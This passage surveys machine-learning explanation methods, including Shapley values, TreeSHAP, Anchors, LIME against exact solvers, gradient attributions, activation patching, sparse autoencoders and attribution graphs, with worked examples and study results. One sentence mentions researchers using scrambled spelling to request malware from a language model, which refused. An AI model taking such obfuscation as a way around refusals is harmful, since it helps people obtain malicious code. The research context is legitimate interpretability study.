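Revealing C, the missing guarantor, lowers the expected output by 0.25 in the three orders where C comes before A, because the applicant might still be a new customer. In the other three orders, revealing C changes nothing, because the applicant is already known to be an existing customer, for whom a guarantor is irrelevant. The average over all six orders is −0.125. The same calculation gives 0.25 for A and 0.375 for B, and the three values add up to 0.5.

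Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the name SHAP for Shapley values calculated from conditional expectations like those in the table. They showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. *Local accuracy* means that the numbers plus the average output equal the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number does not fall.

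This is a strong result, but it holds for a given set of coalition values. Filling in the table differently gives different Shapley values with the same three properties.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if it weights coalitions differently. In their method, KernelSHAP, a coalition of s features out of M has the weight

weight = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

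where "M choose s" is the number of coalitions of that size. The line must also fit the empty and full coalitions exactly. With three features, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125. With 30 features, a coalition of one has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15.

KernelSHAP weights coalitions so that its line's coefficients equal the Shapley values, not so that the line imitates the model. For the coalition of A alone, the line predicts 0.75, when the true value is 0.5. It therefore makes little sense to judge KernelSHAP by the fidelity of its line.

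The full regression is difficult to compute because the number of coalitions doubles with each new feature. Three features have eight coalitions, while 30 have 1,073,741,824. Lundberg and Lee give the regression's computational complexity as O(2^M + M³), where M is the number of features, so in practice the method samples some coalitions and estimates the rest.

Each coalition also takes many queries, because the estimator fills in the missing features with values from many other people's records and averages the outputs. With 100 records, a complete calculation for 30 features would take 107 billion queries. The usual shortcut assumes that all features are independent and draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. That assumption holds for the bank's three facts but seldom for real data.

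### TreeSHAP

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) avoid this computation for decision trees by reading the tree instead of querying it. Their method, TreeSHAP, uses the splits, the outputs at the leaves (the ends of the branches) and the number of training cases that reached each point in the tree. If a coalition does not include the feature at a split, the method follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases.

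The saving comes from working leaf by leaf. A leaf depends only on the features along its own path, however many other features the model has. The bank's tree has two leaves that approve a loan:

- An existing customer with a steady income reaches the first. With no facts known, a quarter of applicants get there. Revealing A = 1 and B = 1 raises this share to 1, and the gain of 0.75 splits equally, 0.375 to each.
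- A new customer with a guarantor reaches the second, again a quarter of applicants. For this applicant, A = 1 and C = 0 each rule it out, so the loss of 0.25 splits into −0.125 for each.

Adding the contributions from the two leaves gives A 0.25, B 0.375 and C −0.125, the same values as before, without going through the coalitions. It also shows that C's score is negative because the missing guarantor ruled out a route to approval, even though this applicant would not have taken that route.

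In a deeper tree, TreeSHAP tracks the share of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf, because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the direct calculation takes O(T L 2^M) time and TreeSHAP takes O(T L D²). A feature's score for a sum of trees is the sum of its scores for each tree, so the method extends to large collections. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds. The direct calculation would have needed 2^100 coalitions.

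Reading a model's structure does not guarantee a sensible attribution, though. An older method, named after Saabas, follows the applicant's path down the tree and credits the feature tested at each split with the change in expected output. It therefore uses only one order of features, the order in which the tree happens to test them. For the bank's applicant, it gives A no credit, since existing customers get loans as often as everyone else, and B the whole 0.5.

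Lundberg and colleagues show that this method is inconsistent. Their first example tree outputs a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. For someone with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives cough 40 points. The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more, but the Saabas method gives it only 25 points because this tree tests cough first. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Two common measures of a feature's importance to a whole tree, the number of splits that use it and the total improvement from those splits, are inconsistent in the same way.

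TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values from the coalition values it uses, but those coalition values can differ from true conditional expectations. Suppose a tree splits only on income, which is high or low with equal chance, and postcode always matches income. For an approved high-income applicant, TreeSHAP gives income 0.5 and postcode 0 because the tree never tests postcode. With true conditional expectations, each gets 0.25 because postcode predicts the decision as well as income does. TreeSHAP's scores here show which features the model uses, rather than what someone could infer from each feature. Both sets of scores are Shapley values, so a report of SHAP scores is incomplete without the method used to handle missing features.

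### Which answer suits which question

The bank's applicant now has several explanations, and they differ on the guarantor. Estimation error did not cause the difference, because each calculation covered every possible applicant.

| Question | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|
| How far did each fact move the expected output from the average? | A +0.25, B +0.375, C −0.125 |
| Which facts are enough to guarantee the loan? | A = 1 and B = 1 |
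| Which single change would lose the loan? | Becoming a new customer, or losing the steady income |
| Which facts best predict the output for similar applicants? | A and B with a narrow width, B and C with a very wide one |

Shapley values compare the applicant with the whole population, and in that comparison the missing guarantor does count. Someone who knew nothing else about the applicant would rightly lower their estimate on learning that there was no guarantor. This comparison could suit an analyst who averages the size of the scores over many applicants to find out how much guarantors matter across all of the bank's decisions.

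The same score can mislead a person who wants to know what to do. If the bank refuses an existing customer with no steady income and no guarantor, the Shapley values are 0 for A (existing customer), −0.375 for B (steady income) and −0.125 for C (guarantor). Finding a guarantor would not help, because the tree doesn't use C for existing customers, but the customer might reasonably conclude from C's negative value that it would. A counterfactual explanation would show that only a steady income would change the decision.

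Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that a model may not compute attributions, in which case there are none to recover. The bank's tree, for example, tests two facts and returns an answer without ever computing the number −0.125. Full access to the model makes the calculation exact and fast, but someone still has to choose which question it answers.

People's intuitions don't settle the choice either. Lundberg and colleagues showed their first disease tree to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that people find Shapley values plausible, but only for a tree in which the two symptoms have symmetrical roles. The bank's tree is harder, because one of its features is irrelevant to some applicants and decisive for others.

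### Anchors and abductive explanations

"The bank lends to existing customers with a steady income" is a *sufficient reason* because no other fact can change the output while those two hold. It is also minimal, since neither fact is enough alone. Researchers call such a reason an *abductive explanation* when they have proved that it has no exceptions. A query-only method can look for the same kind of rule by sampling, but can only estimate how often the rule holds.

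*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses sampling to find a rule with a *precision* of at least τ, usually 0.95. Precision is the share of cases matching the rule that get the same output as the case being explained. Among the rules that qualify, the method prefers the one that covers the most cases. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the bank's applicant, "existing customer" has a precision of 0.5, "no guarantor" 0.25 and "steady income" 0.75. Adding "existing customer" to "steady income" raises precision to 1, and the search stops with a rule that covers a quarter of all applicants. If τ were 0.7, the search could stop at "steady income", a shorter rule that is wrong for a quarter of the applicants it matches.

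Real models have too many possible inputs to check, so Anchors samples cases that match each candidate rule. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps ten rules under consideration so that it can recover from an early mistake. It guarantees, with high probability, that the resulting rule's true precision is at least τ on the population it sampled from.

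Ribeiro and colleagues compared these rules with LIME in a study of 26 students, who predicted a model's output on new cases and could answer "I don't know". On a census dataset about incomes, 100 per cent of students' predictions were right after they had seen one anchor, compared with 68.3 per cent after one LIME explanation and 54.8 per cent after none. With the anchor, they made predictions for only 43.1 per cent of cases, compared with 89.2 per cent with LIME, but took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. After two explanations, however, they were slightly more accurate with LIME on the same dataset, at 89.9 per cent compared with 87.4. On data about released prisoners, about 98 per cent of predictions were right after a single explanation of either kind. Rules probably help mainly by showing where they apply, so that readers know when to abstain.

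Rules become long near a decision boundary. The model gave one person a 57 per cent chance of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including country, race, age group and occupation. Almost any change to the record would have changed the prediction, so the rule was accurate but applied to very few other people.

An abductive explanation replaces the sampling with a proof. One procedure starts with all of the applicant's facts fixed and tries to release them one by one, letting each vary. With C released, every applicant with A = 1 and B = 1 still gets the loan, so C can be left out. With B also released, an existing customer without a steady income is a counterexample, so B must stay fixed. With A released instead, a new customer without a guarantor is a counterexample, so A must stay fixed too. Each check is quick in a tree because the program only has to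 follow the branches that the fixed facts allow.

A proved reason is always true, but it may not be the only minimal one. If the applicant also had a guarantor, "existing customer with a steady income" would still be enough, but so would "steady income and a guarantor", which leads to the loan on either branch. The procedure returns one of these, depending on the order in which it releases the facts.

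In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used logic to check how far the sampled rules could be trusted. They trained small neural networks whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, so the whole network can be rewritten as a logical formula. For the census data, the formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. They then generated anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets and used a counting program to estimate how many of all the inputs matching each rule received the output the rule predicted.

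| Dataset | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending after prison | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Online loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The precision reported by Anchors averaged above 0.99 on all three datasets, and the errors were mostly overestimates. The figures are average gaps between the reported and counted precision, not the share of rules that failed. If a rule's precision is 0.34 lower than reported, about a third of the inputs that match the rule get a different output from the one it predicts. "Near" inputs differ from the original in at most half of the features that the rule does not constrain.

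Some of the gap arises because Anchors draws on rows of real data, while the count treats every combination of features as equally likely, including combinations that no real person has. A rule could be right for nearly all actual borrowers and still do badly in the count. A reported 0.99 is therefore no guarantee for unusual applicants, who may be the ones an auditor worries about, though the result doesn't show that Anchors misestimated its own measure of precision.

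### How close LIME comes to the best linear explanation

If LIME gives a poor explanation, the cause could be its lack of access to the model's internals or the way it uses its queries. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (September 2026) help to separate these causes by comparing LIME with an exact solver that also has no internal access and fits the same kind of explanation to the same sampled outputs.

The solver finds the linear explanation with the lowest fidelity error, a scaled average of the squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's near the case being explained. The explanation can use at most k coefficients and must match the model's output exactly on the case itself, which is the local accuracy property of Shapley values. The experiment covered ten cases from each of 16 datasets. The target models were small neural networks with outputs between −1 and 1, k was 5,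 and each method received 5,000 samples.

LIME's fidelity was about as good as the solver's or better. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, LIME's error was 0.094 and the solver's was 0.104. LIME could beat a proven optimum only by violating one of its constraints, and it violated local accuracy in all 160 cases. The average gap between LIME's line and the model's actual output ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, depending on the dataset. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, more than half the distance between "yes" and "no". LIME's apparent advantage in fidelity increased with the size of the gap, with a correlation of 0.92.

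The very wide LIME fit, which listed B and C, gave the bank's applicant a score of 0.5, although the model's actual output was 1. The bank refuses half of the applicants to whom that fit gives the same score. Koriche and colleagues call this kind of failure *relevance error*, meaning how much the model's outputs differ, on average, among inputs that the explanation does not distinguish from the case. LIME's relevance error was 1.3 times the solver's at the median. It was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, and on a credit approval dataset it was six times as high (0.043 compared with 0.007).

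Each dataset had only ten cases, and the variation within it was often as large as the averages, so the ratios for single datasets are rough. Their direction is consistent enough to take seriously. Relevance is also the measure the authors designed their method to improve, although the solver does this indirectly, by minimising fidelity error under the constraint. They prove that for explanations with local accuracy, relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times fidelity error, where σ here is larger for a tighter neighbourhood. In the experiment, this factor is 4.79. The proof does not cover LIME's explanations, whose ratio reached 5.22 on one dataset.

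More queries did not help LIME. On the four datasets tested with different numbers of samples, the constrained methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Much of LIME's shortfall on this measure therefore comes from its design rather than its limited access to the model, and a query-only method can fix it. The exact solver proved its answer optimal in every case only for datasets with up to 69 yes-or-no features. With more features, it usually reached its two-minute limit, but a faster approximate method gave almost identical results in under 0.15 seconds on a graphics processor, even with 1,652 features.

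### Exact methods on larger models

For tree models, the main obstacle to an exact explanation is its length. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) turns every branch of a random forest into a rule. With each rule's votes attached, the full set reproduces the forest's outputs exactly. But one forest trained on flight data has 100 trees with more than 32,000 branches each, or over 3 million rules. The method therefore removes weak conditions and rules, and searches for a good balance between fidelity and size. The resulting set is short enough to read but is no longer equivalent to the forest.

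Proved reasons for single decisions have a similar problem. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan approval that is guaranteed only when six facts are fixed, including age of account, citizenship and years in employment. Fixing just two of the six, income and debt-to-income ratio, might lead to approval for all but 2 per cent of matching applicants. Most people would probably prefer the shorter reason if it came with its error rate.

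Finding the shortest reason is hard even with complete access to the model. The program has to choose among all small sets of features and, for each set, consider every way of filling in the others. Koriche and colleagues collect the known results:

- For neural networks and random forests, deciding whether a guaranteed reason of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. This class covers problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", and computer scientists believe it to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.
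- Allowing a small error rate makes the problem NP^PP-hard for neural networks, because the program must also count exceptions among exponentially many inputs. Their own paper proves the same for linear explanations. For a single decision tree, the version with errors is NP-hard.
- Approximation does not offer a general way out. For neural networks and decision trees alike, it is NP-hard to guarantee a reason much closer to the shortest than the trivial one that lists every feature.

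These worst-case results do not rule out fast answers for particular models, and the counting program handled networks with about 25 units per layer. Finding a minimal reason, which may not be the shortest, is also easier because it takes only one check per feature. On a neural network, though, each check requires a search through all the inputs that share the fixed values, while on a tree it only requires following the branches consistent with those values. Trees are easier to check because their branches already divide the inputs into explicit cases, which is also why TreeSHAP is fast.

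A proof can also concern a network's accuracy over all inputs instead of one decision. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long. The researchers used what they had learned about the weights to shorten it, and tested 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was noise in the weights that followed no pattern they could describe. A proof has to allow for the worst case of this noise, and these allowances compound with each step of the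 calculation.

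## Reading the internals of a neural network

Exact proofs are feasible only for decision trees and very small networks. For larger networks, researchers rely on readouts, which are scores, word lists or diagrams that a program computes from gradients, activations and weights. Two readouts of the same network can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. This can happen even in a single unit with two inputs.

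### Three scores for one unit

Take a unit that computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). At the input (1, 1), its output is 1.

*Gradient times input*, the attribution calculated earlier for the lending network, gives both inputs a score of 1, because the output here rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. The scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. The difference comes from the −1 in the formula, which belongs to neither input.

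*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline, here (0, 0), and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the line

Along this line the two inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The output stays at zero until both reach 0.5, so the gradient with respect to each input is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the change in output between the baseline and the input.

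*Removal* sets one input to zero and runs the unit again. With x₁ at zero, the output is max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The same is true for x₂, so removing either input removes the whole output.

The results differ because gradient times input applies the slope at one point all the way down to zero. Integrated gradients also counts the flat stretch, and it divides a fixed total between the inputs. Removal measures the effect of losing one input while the other stays. Gradient times input agrees with removal at (1, 1) only because the output falls in a straight line as x₁ alone goes to zero. At (2, 0.5) the output is 1.5, and gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 2, but removing x₁ lowers the output by only 1.5.

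A second unit, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), outputs 1 if either input is 1. The table compares the two units at (1, 1).

| | Both inputs needed: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Either input enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Drop in output when one input is set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when both are set to zero | 1 | 1 |

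Integrated gradients gives the same scores to both units, so a reader cannot tell whether both inputs were necessary or either one was enough. The other two methods distinguish the units, but they suggest that neither input matters to the second unit. Only removing both inputs together shows that they do matter.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The relevance of each component is its activation multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the layers above. The rules for calculating the coefficients are designed to keep the total relevance the same at every layer.

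*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) states that for a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, the simplest rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Other parts of a language model need their own rules, because plain gradients would count some contributions twice. For example, if a unit multiplies 2 by 3, the gradient for each factor is the other factor, so gradient times input gives each factor 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. The "half-rule" gives each factor 3.

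Language models also contain attention, which controls how much information the model copies from each earlier word, and normalisation, which rescales activations. The rules treat the attention weights and the scaling factor as constants. This keeps the totals correct, but the scores leave out any influence a word had by changing the attention weights.

### Swapping activations

*Activation patching* tests whether a component affects a model's output by replacing the component's activation with one from a different run. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a version with the two names swapped, then runs the first sentence again with one component's activation copied from the second run. If the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" falls, that component affects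 the answer.

Each component needs its own run, which is slow for a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

This is the same straight-line extrapolation as gradient times input, and it can fail badly in deep networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Tom and Anna. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, the layers that process each word position separately, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. Their method, RelP (relevance patching), replaces the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation. It needs about as much computation and reached a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for the outputs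 of attention layers.

These scores can also pick out a *circuit*, a small set of components that together carry out a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons with which Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

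circuit faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

This score measures preserved behaviour, so despite its name it is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness in the sense used in earlier sections. RelP found a circuit of about 200 neurons with a score close to 1. Integrated gradients did worse in almost every setting, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

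That result seems to conflict with the findings of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. In a smaller model, Pythia-70M, they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same kind of behaviour, but only about 100 sparse autoencoder features to explain most of it. Much of the difference probably comes from where researchers measure. Arora and colleagues measured the activations inside each MLP block, where each neuron has its own threshold, while earlier work had measured the block's output. This change made their circuits about 100 times smaller. However, both studies used short sentence templates, and a circuit for verb endings may not explain much about how a model writes an essay.

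### Information a model holds and information it uses

The *logit lens* ranks words by applying the model's final conversion step to an activation from a middle layer. If "Paris" ranks first, the activation already contains information that points to Paris, though later layers may not use it.

Suppose the lending network from the first section had a third hidden unit that copied the applicant's age and had a weight of zero in the final score. Anyone who read the activations could recover the age exactly, but swapping another applicant's age into that unit would never change a decision.

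*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 720 language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten named fields. Gradient-based scores varied mostly with whether the tree used a field, and these were the readouts that helped predict the models' decisions. Scores from most other readouts, including the logit lens, varied mainly with the field's identity and value. A model has to represent both to read the input, whether or not they affect its decision.

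A component can predict a concept well without being specific to it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) selected neurons that separated texts containing a particular two-word phrase from texts without it. The average score across 1,500 phrases was 0.988, where 1 is perfect separation. But in the text that activated each neuron most strongly, almost none of the neurons were responding to the phrase.

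Attribution scores are therefore best used to choose which components to test. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misclassified a photograph of a melanoma after someone overlaid the word "regular" on it. The component ranked highest by activation × gradient was one that responds to text. When the researchers set that component to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis, which is much better evidence than the ranking that the text caused the error.

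They also interviewed eight machine learning practitioners who debugged image models, first with attributions alone and then with controls for changing components. With the controls, all eight began to test hypotheses by intervening, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded. The controls always came second, so practice may explain some of this change. All eight corrected the models' errors, but some did so without working out what was wrong.

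### Saliency maps and randomised weights

A saliency map shows the attribution scores of an image's pixels as light and dark areas. A map that explains a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down.

When the network's upper layers were randomised, maps of plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any trained model. Methods that multiply the gradients by the input have a related problem, because the outline of the input image remains recognisable even when the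 gradients are random.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) later explained part of the failure. It examined methods that change the normal backward calculation, including several versions of relevance propagation. When a method's rules keep mainly positive contributions, repeated multiplication pushes the result towards the same pattern regardless of what the later layers contain, so the map depends very little on which class the model predicted.

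In a 2023 paper, Binder and colleagues pointed out that a map of pure noise easily passes randomisation checks. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves the strongest activations in the lower layers in place. These are still likely to drive the output, so a good map should keep some of its structure. A method whose maps hardly change is suspect, but the size of the change is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

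### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions give stronger evidence than attributions, but they can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A layer with four activations, h₁ to h₄, feeds three hidden units, and the network chooses class A if any of the three units is active. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Real inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and real inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero for all four patterns.

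To find the direction that represents class A, a researcher might subtract the average B activation from the average A activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B case produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two stay at zero. The network switches to class A, but the switch depends on a unit that is inactive for every real input, so it does not confirm that the researcher has found how the network recognises that class.

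Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a third class normally wins only when another signal reaches 1, but after an intervention that seems harmless, it wins once that signal passes 0.75.

Interventions often produce unnatural activations. Some published experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues measured three popular kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and found that all three moved activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would. The results can still be right, because a change in a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the output.

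One remedy is to add a penalty during the search for a direction that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the activations more natural without reducing the intervention's success rate. The researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

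### Sparse autoencoders and the concepts they miss

Patching a whole layer shows that something in it matters, but not which concept. Sparse autoencoders look for the separate concepts in two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from these values:

features = g(W × (x − b) + c)

x ≈ sum of (feature value × feature direction) + constant

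W, b and c are learned numbers, and g sets low values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but stores three concepts, "loan", "river" and "music", as arrows of length 1 spaced 120° apart. The arrow for "loan" is (1, 0), so the layer's activation is (1, 0) when only "loan" is present. An encoder that takes the dot product of this activation with each arrow gets 1 for "loan" and −0.5 for each of the other two. g then removes the negative values, so the encoder can identify which of the three concepts is present from only two neurons.

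If "loan" and "river" occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The same comparison gives 0.5 for each and −1 for "music". The encoder identifies the right concepts but at half their strength, so the decoder rebuilds only half the activation. The method works best when few concepts are active at once. Real autoencoders learn better encoders than this one, but they also leave part of the activation unexplained.

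*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites for comparison an older test that replaced the activations of one layer in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because most of the improvement in training comes early. In the small language model studied in the paper, a similar figure of 11.8 per cent corresponded to a rise in prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94. Still, the reconstruction had lost much of what GPT-4 learned in the last nine-tenths of its training.

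Adding features to a dictionary can fill gaps, but it also tends to divide broad concepts into narrow ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *absorption*, a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, and the broad feature no longer activates on them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result in *Circuit Tracing* with a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles." They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became less general as the dictionary grew. A researcher who searched this dictionary for a single "say during" feature would not find one, even though the model can produce the word in all twelve contexts.

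### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the features there produce the features at a later point. Between the two points there may be an MLP block with thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed *transcoders* to describe this step in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a wide layer in which few features are active at a time.

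Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. They use these to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt:

1. Substitute transcoder features for the MLP blocks.
2. Run the prompt, keeping the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values in the original model.
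3. Add the difference between each MLP block's real output and its reconstruction as an "error node".
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it influences. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output.

When attention and normalisation are held fixed, the weights of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to the feature's value before its threshold is applied. The last step, pruning, typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

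The 18-layer model in the study completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for writing each word's first letter to a feature for "DAG". According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, several groups have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

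Fixing the attention patterns leaves out some important mechanisms. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

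Error nodes are another limitation, because nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

With its error nodes included, a graph's model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the given prompt. This match is not evidence of quality, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for that input, since the errors are different for every input.

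A harder test leaves out the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two figures are not comparable, because the first excludes every case in which the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, which removes the easy words, while the second comes from a small set of prompts written for that study.

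Measuring the accuracy of each replacement layer separately can also overstate how well the layers work together. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), every replacement layer explained more than 0.6 of the variance in the original layer's output, but small errors in one layer become inputs to the next. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only its late layers, and worse when they replaced all its layers.

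Two further scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines *completeness* as the share of each node's inputs that come from features or input words, weighted by the node's influence on the output. *Replacement* is the share of whole paths from input to output that never touch an error node. In one example graph by Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. A graph built with separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. A graph could score well on both and still describe the wrong mechanism, because the scores measure only how much the features account for within the graph.

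A researcher has to check the mechanism by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. In the graphs, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the graph's version of it, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The differences grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the effects became especially unreliable. A graph is therefore better evidence that one feature promotes another a few layers later than it is of how strongly the first feature affects the final answer.

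The measured size of an effect can also depend on the transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used the same procedure with several transcoders to steer open models towards a different word in a poem. The best result multiplied the word's probability by 3.8 with one transcoder and by about 10 million with another. Ratios like these can be misleading when the starting probability is tiny. In one case the probability rose 33,860-fold but reached only 0.009.

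Cross-layer transcoders may also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network with known logic, in which the first layer makes two comparisons and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder can reproduce the network's outputs perfectly with features that go straight from the inputs to the answer. Training encourages this shortcut because an active early feature can write to later layers with little extra penalty, whereas activating another feature later increases the penalty. A graph drawn from such a transcoder would suggest that the model looked up the answer, when it actually computed it in stages.

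Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more general doubt about what transcoders learn. They examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were nearly copies of single neurons in the original model. In late layers, these features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. They then compared how the outputs of a transcoder and the original MLP block respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron-like features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

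The other features also varied from one training run to the next. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained identically except for their random starting values, had only about 22,000 closely matching features. With one training method, many of the features that did not resemble neurons stayed close to their random starting values. Retraining the transcoder could therefore change a graph built on such features.

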